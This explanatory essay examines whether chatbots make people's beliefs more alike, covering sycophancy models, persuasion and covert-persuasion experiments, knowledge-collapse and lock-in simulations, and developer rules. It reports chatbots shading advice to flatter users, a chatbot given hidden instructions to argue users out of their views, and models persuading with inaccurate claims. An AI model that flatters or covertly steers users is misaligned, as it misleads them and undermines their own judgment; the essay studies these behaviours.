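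Information from a biased adviser can still make people's decisions more alike if they allow for the bias. Suppose two people each have $100 to invest. The first is inclined to put $80 in shares, and the second $20. A chatbot estimates that $50 is best but shifts its advice $10 towards each person's inclination, recommending $60 to the first and $40 to the second. If both expect this shift and correct for it, both infer the $50 estimate. If each then chooses the midpoint between that estimate and their initial amount, they invest $65 and $35, and the gap between them falls from $60 to $30.

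Now suppose the chatbot shades its advice by $30 while users still expect $10. It recommends $80 and $20, they correct these to $70 and $30, and they choose $75 and $25. The gap is now $50, which is still smaller than at the start. More generally, if the users' first ideas are m above and below the chatbot's estimate, and u is the shading they fail to expect, then giving weight w to the corrected advice leaves a gap of

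2[(1 − w)m + wu]

This is smaller than the original gap of 2m whenever u is less than m. Sycophancy therefore widens the gap between people only when the unexpected part, u, is larger than m, their initial distance from the chatbot's estimate.

Consistent with this account, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement. But the researchers did not assign people to be regular users, so the two groups may differ in other ways. People also don't always make this correction, as Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle shows, although the chatbot in that puzzle offered only examples, while the advice chatbot also gave counterarguments and facts.

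The size of the effect is uncertain. Three of the tasks offered only two options, where extra randomness in people's choices tends to narrow the gap between the two groups. Replacing these choices with people's certainty about them lowered the estimate of how much the gap shrank from about 0.21 standard deviations to 0.13.

A smaller gap between two averages also doesn't guarantee that everyone's choices became more alike. For two groups of equal size, a gap of g contributes (g/2)² to the total variance. If total variance without a chat is set to 1, the gap contributes 0.26 without a chat and 0.16 after an ordinary chat. If variance within the groups stayed the same, total variance would fall by about 10%. But if variance within the groups rose by about 13%, total variance would not fall.

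The experiment left out most subjects on which people's choices express their identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm there. To check whether their ordinary chatbot was less sycophantic than most, they gave the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them were sycophantic too, and about three-quarters were less so than the chatbot in the experiment.

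Another experiment, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, shows why it might matter that people use the same system. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of a biased AI system that was not a chatbot. They changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% when it matched. At these rates, if people split evenly on a set of faces and all saw the same AI answer, about 66% would end up giving that answer, and the chance that two people agree would rise from 50% to 55%. It would stay at 50% if each person consulted a different system and the systems' answers were unrelated.

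### Beliefs

Several experiments show that a chatbot or writing assistant can change what people say they believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People's posts and their answers to a survey afterwards both moved towards the assistant's side.

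*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested the idea again with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

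Conversation can have a larger effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), leading models and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy in conversations with people recruited online. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In a separate test, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

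The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

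The researchers contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

All these experiments ensured that a persuasive exchange took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the exchange has to arise by itself. They built a chatbot service, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of those voters to groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the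 end.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts correspond to increases of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The margin of error for the 1-point increase runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hidden argument may have had no effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity explains only part of the small effect. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected nobody else, the effect on those people was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations,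 only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The hidden remarks totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that it would soon have shrunk. People in the hidden persuasion group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Suspicion may also weaken persuasion, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates.

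### Why persuasion is not convergence

An experiment on persuasion measures how far people move towards the side a chatbot argues for. Whether they become more alike depends on which side each person hears. Suppose half of a population rates a policy 30 out of 100, the other half rates it 70, and a chatbot moves everyone 10 points towards the side it argues for. If it argues for the policy with everyone, the two halves stay 40 points apart. The gap narrows to 20 points if it argues against each person's existing view, and widens to 60 if it argues for that view.

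| What the chatbot argues | Opponents end at | Supporters end at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| For the policy, to everyone | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Against each user's own view | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| For each user's own view | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The persuasive effect is 10 points in each of the last three rows, but the population converges in only one of them. Velez and colleagues' hidden instructions correspond to the third row, so any success would have brought opponents and supporters together by design. A sycophantic chatbot is closer to the last row. In the writing experiments, different people were given assistants that argued for opposite sides, so two populations that each used a different assistant would have moved apart.

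If everyone heard the same case, opinions might still converge somewhat, because opponents can move further toward a position than people who already support it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. Science News raises the possibility that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population's view of a policy. The model would have to favor the same side with everybody, and the subject would have to come up often enough. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

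Standard chatbots may have little effect on firm political views. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised issues. Standard chatbots did not change people's attitudes, but versions instructed to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did. Beliefs about unfamiliar factual subjects may be easier to change, and people are more likely to ask a chatbot about those subjects.

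A direct test of convergence would randomly assign people to one chatbot, a different one or none, then track their beliefs for months. If shared systems make people think alike, beliefs should become less varied among users of the same chatbot than among users of different chatbots or people with none. Researchers do not seem to have published such a test. Velez and colleagues' field experiment comes closest, with weekly surveys over eight weeks, but it tracked opinion on only one policy. Every participant also had a chatbot, so if opinions had become more alike in the group with the unmodified chatbot, the experiment could not have shown whether the chatbot or the news was responsible.

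## Would uniform answers harm shared knowledge, and when are they right?

Suppose 1,000 people answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and each has a 10% chance of getting any given question wrong. If their errors are independent, about 100 people will be wrong on each question, and the majority will almost always be right. If all 1,000 rely on one source with the same 10% error rate, each person is wrong just as often, but they are all wrong on the same one question in ten, and nobody in the group has the right answer to correct the others.

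| Where people get their answers | Average number wrong per question | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, each 90% accurate | 100 | Almost never |
| 400 from one source, 600 separately, all 90% accurate | 100 | Almost never |
| All from one source, 90% accurate | 100 | One question in 10 |
| All from one source, 99% accurate | 10 | One question in 100 |

In the second row, when the source is wrong, so are the 400 people who use it and about 60 of the others, which leaves about 540 who are right. If a share s of people rely on the source, the majority stays right as long as 0.9(1 − s) is more than 0.5, so s can be as high as 44%. In the last row, people are wrong a tenth as often, which is the argument for a common source, although the remaining mistakes are harder to find because everyone shares them.

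Real chatbot users fall between these cases, since different models share many but not all of their errors, and most people also have other sources. The example also leaves out that what people read today affects what they write, which later readers and models learn from.

### Cheap answers and rare knowledge

Andrew Peterson calls one possible result knowledge collapse, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). In his 2024 model, a community tries to learn about a subject whose range of knowledge forms a bell-shaped curve, with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each person can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, or pay less for a draw from an AI system that returns only the middle. People's recent draws form the public's picture of the subject. With Peterson's default settings,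 that picture was 2.3 times as far from the truth when AI answers were discounted by 20% as when they were not discounted.

The people in the model can avoid this if they value rare knowledge enough to make the extra effort to find it. Suppose a visit to an archive takes two hours longer than asking a chatbot, and one visit in 20 turns up something the chatbot would have missed. The visit is worthwhile only if such a find is worth more than 40 hours of the visitor's time. It might be for a historian, but not for someone settling an argument at dinner. Other people also benefit when the historian publishes the find. Since the historian puts in all the time but gets only part of the benefit, people will probably look for rare knowledge less often than would be best for everyone.

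Peterson assumes that the AI cannot reach the tails. Kirsten and colleagues found that real chatbots can often do so when users press them. How far Peterson's model applies therefore depends on how much chatbots leave out by default and how often users ask for more.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines another model of knowledge collapse, in which people make less effort as AI improves and so stop adding to the knowledge that both they and the AI depend on. The result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which the model's creators did not measure. They also assume that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend. They propose making AI deliberately imprecise so that people keep working things out for themselves. The paper rejects this as mostly infeasible, because companies compete on accuracy and governments would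 struggle to impose it. It recommends investing in institutions that collect and check human knowledge.

Knowledge could also narrow even if people keep writing everything themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates models that retrieve their own earlier answers, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article about them by hand. An AI-text detector would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. If another chatbot later retrieves the article, the article will look like an independent human opinion.

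### Copying is safer when people notice failures

Relying on others' answers can leave a population no better off, even if each person gains by it at first. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this paradox in 1988. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and the effort of working it out takes away 2, so people who work it out get 8. Copying takes no effort, but copied answers go out of date as the world changes. While few people copy, a copied answer might be right 95% of the time and worth 9.5 points on average, so more people start copying. Fewer people then do research, and copied answers get worse until they are right only 80% of the time and worth 8 points on average. At that point nobody gains by switching, and the population averages 8 points, the same as before anyone copied.

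According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated this in a population that could also learn from an AI system that tracks the population's average belief. The paradox remained, but it disappeared when people could override the AI by learning for themselves after a copied answer failed. In the example above, if one copied answer in five is wrong and people replace only the wrong ones, the average payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8, or 9.6.

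This works only if people can tell that an answer has failed. A cook will notice a bad recipe on tasting the food, but a reader who is given the wrong cause of a war may never find out. To catch that error, people would have to check a source, which they seldom do from an AI summary.

### When models learn from the people they taught

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues argue that a population can become confident of something false through a feedback loop, in which models and users learn from each other, combined with too much trust in the models.

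In a simplified example, ten people each make one independent estimate of the same quantity. An estimate's precision is one divided by its variance, and the precisions of independent estimates add up when the estimates are combined. If each estimate has a precision of 1, a model's answer that combines all ten has a precision of 10. If each person then treats that answer as new evidence and combines it with their own estimate, they will calculate a precision of 11, although the group made only ten estimates.

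The next version of the model learns from these updated beliefs. Ten people with a precision of 11 each give it a total precision of 110, so when they consult it again, each person's precision rises to 121. After a third round it is 1,331. Nobody has made a new observation, and the average estimate is exactly as wrong as at the start. But a person who then sees new evidence with a precision of 1 will give it less than a thousandth of the weight, so even good evidence hardly changes their mind. The loop would not make people more confident if they recognised that the model was repeating their own views back to them.

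Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which such a loop reduced the diversity of beliefs. Diversity began to fall well before beliefs locked in, so researchers could look for early signs of lock-in. In the ChatGPT conversations collected in WildChat, the team found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of some new model versions. They call this partial support for their hypothesis. The narrowing is weak evidence of false beliefs, because the dataset records what people and chatbots wrote, and a new version may also attract different users or tasks.

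### A thousand laboratories with one adviser

A narrower range of approaches can do harm even if nobody believes anything false. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated communities of 100 research teams working on the same problem, such as finding a drug for a neglected disease. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no choices about its methods. The quality of a team's strategy, d, is

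f(d) = (1/N) Σ_i φ_i(d_i; S(d_i))

Here N is 20, and φ_i is the contribution of choice d_i. That contribution also depends on K other choices, S(d_i), where K is 9 in the main results. For instance, a method of analysis might work well for hospital patients who take every dose but badly for a village trial in which many people miss doses. A team can therefore get stuck with a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a much better combination exists.

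The AI can advise on ten of the choices, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to allow for patients' habits. In each round, a team copies its most successful neighbour, tries changing one choice within its own expertise or asks the AI. The team adopts only changes that improve its strategy, so bad advice only wastes a round.

In the first experiment, the AI told every team to adopt the ten computational choices of the team currently doing best. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with communities that had no AI. They measured diversity by counting the choices on which pairs of teams differed, summed over the whole search. Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25% on average.

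Whether the loss did harm depended on how easily the problem split into two parts. Each choice depended on ten choices, including itself. If at least eight of the ten were the same type as the choice itself, computational or not, uniform advice usually led to better final strategies, especially when teams used it sparingly. If seven or fewer were, uniform advice brought little benefit, and heavy use made the final strategies worse because the leading team's data analysis suited its own trial but not the other teams' trials.

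Uniform advice also helped more at the start than at the end. Teams that could explore only five of the 20 choices on their own kept a small advantage. Teams that could explore 15 made faster early progress with the AI but often finished behind similar teams without it, because they settled too soon on the leader's approach.

In the second experiment, a personalised AI looked at all 20 of a team's choices and named the one computational choice the team would gain most from changing. This improved final strategies across a much wider range of problems. When teams used it sparingly, diversity stayed at the level of communities without AI or rose slightly. Recommending a randomly chosen team from the top tenth helped only on problems that split easily, because choosing at random does not make advice suit a team's circumstances. When the two halves of the problem were completely independent,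 random advice did slightly better than personalised advice.

A further test separated the effect of personalisation from that of the size of the change. The AI again recommended another team's whole block of ten choices, but this time it picked the block that best suited the team asking. This advice worked much better than uniform advice, so suiting the team's circumstances was an important reason for the improvement.

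Unlike any chatbot, the simulated adviser knows everything about a team's methods and the true value of each option, and gives advice that teams can check at once. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but teams could still reject its mistakes immediately. Fazelpour and colleagues warn against reading the results as an endorsement of personalisation, because their teams have no beliefs and so cannot suffer from confirmation bias. The personalised adviser responds to a team's circumstances, whereas a chatbot that gives a climate sceptic different facts is responding to an opinion. That would make errors more varied without making anyone better informed.

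### What researchers have observed

These models predict long-run outcomes that researchers have not observed in any real population. Researchers have observed some conditions that could contribute to those outcomes. Chatbots give similar answers to many open-ended requests, different models make some of the same mistakes, and people who write with AI produce more similar texts. There is much less evidence that beliefs are converging, and no study has followed a society's stock of knowledge for long enough to tell whether it is shrinking because of AI.

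In most model families, however, Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more distinct claims than older ones. This is some evidence against a feedback loop that is already steadily narrowing what models say. It does not rule out a later collapse, because the range of claims a model can produce is different from the range people read and remember.

### The case for giving everyone the same answer

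*Narrowing the Horizon* acknowledges that similar answers are not a problem in themselves. When people start with different false beliefs, an accurate common source makes their beliefs more similar by correcting them.

In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. In follow-up studies, the effect also appeared when people thought they were talking to a human, and disappeared when the model had to argue without facts. These results suggest people were responding to evidence rather than deferring to a machine.

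The same ability can also spread errors, so the benefit of a persuasive common source depends on its accuracy. In a 2026 study by Costello and other colleagues, when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, it raised belief in them about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead.

People also relied on shared sources long before chatbots. Hundreds of newspapers might print the same news agency's report, and a whole country's pupils might use one textbook. Biology textbooks taught that humans have 48 chromosomes from the 1920s until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used a better technique and counted 46. This shared error lasted for decades without any AI, but it was in print for anyone to see, and researchers were free to check it under a microscope and correct it.

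The comparison with textbooks holds for chatbots as long as people outside the system keep making their own observations and can get corrections into it. It is weaker in that rival newspapers had reason to expose each other's mistakes, which is harder to do when each mistake appears in a private conversation.

Search engines are a closer comparison. *RAG Collapse* points out that writers who all rely on Google's top results could similarly narrow what is available online, but AI makes it much cheaper to produce articles from the same material. Millions of near-copies can then make one claim look well supported. Search engines and newspapers also influence which subjects people consider important, a power researchers call agenda-setting. *Narrowing the Horizon* argues that a few AI companies could now hold this power. They could influence what people think about even if every answer were accurate,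 because someone still has to choose which facts to include.

### One answer, a range or a disagreement

Whether everyone should get the same answer depends on what the evidence can settle.

| State of the evidence | Example | Suitable answer | Should users get the same one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It settles the question | How many chromosomes do humans have? | One answer | Yes |
| It leaves a known uncertainty | How much would doubling carbon dioxide warm the Earth? | A range and a best estimate | Yes |
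| Experts read it differently | Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | The main positions and why they differ | The main positions, yes |
| It cannot decide between values | Should assisted dying be legal? | The relevant facts and the best case for each side | The facts, yes |
| Many answers are valid | Who is a well-known composer? | One or more examples | No |

When a quantity is uncertain, it is better to give every user the range than to give different users different figures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. If a chatbot told some users 2.5°C and others 4°C, each would get a misleadingly exact figure. Random variation is harmless only in the last row, where all the answers are equally good.

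The hard part is deciding which row a question belongs in. A chatbot misinforms people if it presents the cause of recent global warming as an open debate or the effects of minimum wages as settled. If millions of people use the same model, a single misjudgement reaches all of them. The right row can also change. In 1955, a chatbot would have had good reason to say that humans have 48 chromosomes, but within a year it would have needed to present the new count of 46 as a serious possibility.

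Even a fair account of a disagreement requires choosing what to include. If everyone reads the same summary of two positions, a third may disappear from public debate. Linking to the people who hold each view, or offering to describe less common views, would make this less likely.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on these matters. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic's Claude models should match their confidence to the evidence, even where that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body, and acknowledge when they do not know. They also rule out creating a false impression through true statements or selective emphasis. The one-sided but well-cited answers in Venkit and colleagues' audit would fail this standard.

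Askell and Carlsmith warn that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They therefore want Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid encouraging "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, avoid volunteering opinions and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

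Askell and Carlsmith argue that people can reasonably rely on AI for information they cannot check if the AI is reliable and they would trust it less if it were not. They compare this to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. Current trust in chatbots only partly meets this standard, because readers are barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively by default.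 Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

Following that last rule properly would prevent much of the sycophancy that researchers have measured. The rule also roughly matches the distinction that the simulation of scientists suggests, because it lets the model use what it knows about a person's situation but not change its account of the facts to please them.

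The Spec also tells models not to decide privately what a person "really" wants or what future society should choose (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but the user decides. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. On questions of balance, the difficult cases are those in which people disagree about whether a question is settled.

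Both companies admit that their models do not always follow the rules. OpenAI published early results on adherence with a previous version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Anthropic has an evaluation called Constitutional Adherence, which covers honesty among other principles, according to a third party's notes on *Claude's Constitution*. The 2025 SpecEval study, an outside audit, had AI judges compare 16 models' answers with their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

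Tests of this kind usually grade one answer at a time. This grading can show whether a model hedged a doubtful claim or gave both sides of a debate, but a thousand answers could each pass and still contain the same few facts. To find out whether Claude avoids homogenising views, Anthropic would have to compare answers across many users and check whether the users' views had become more alike.
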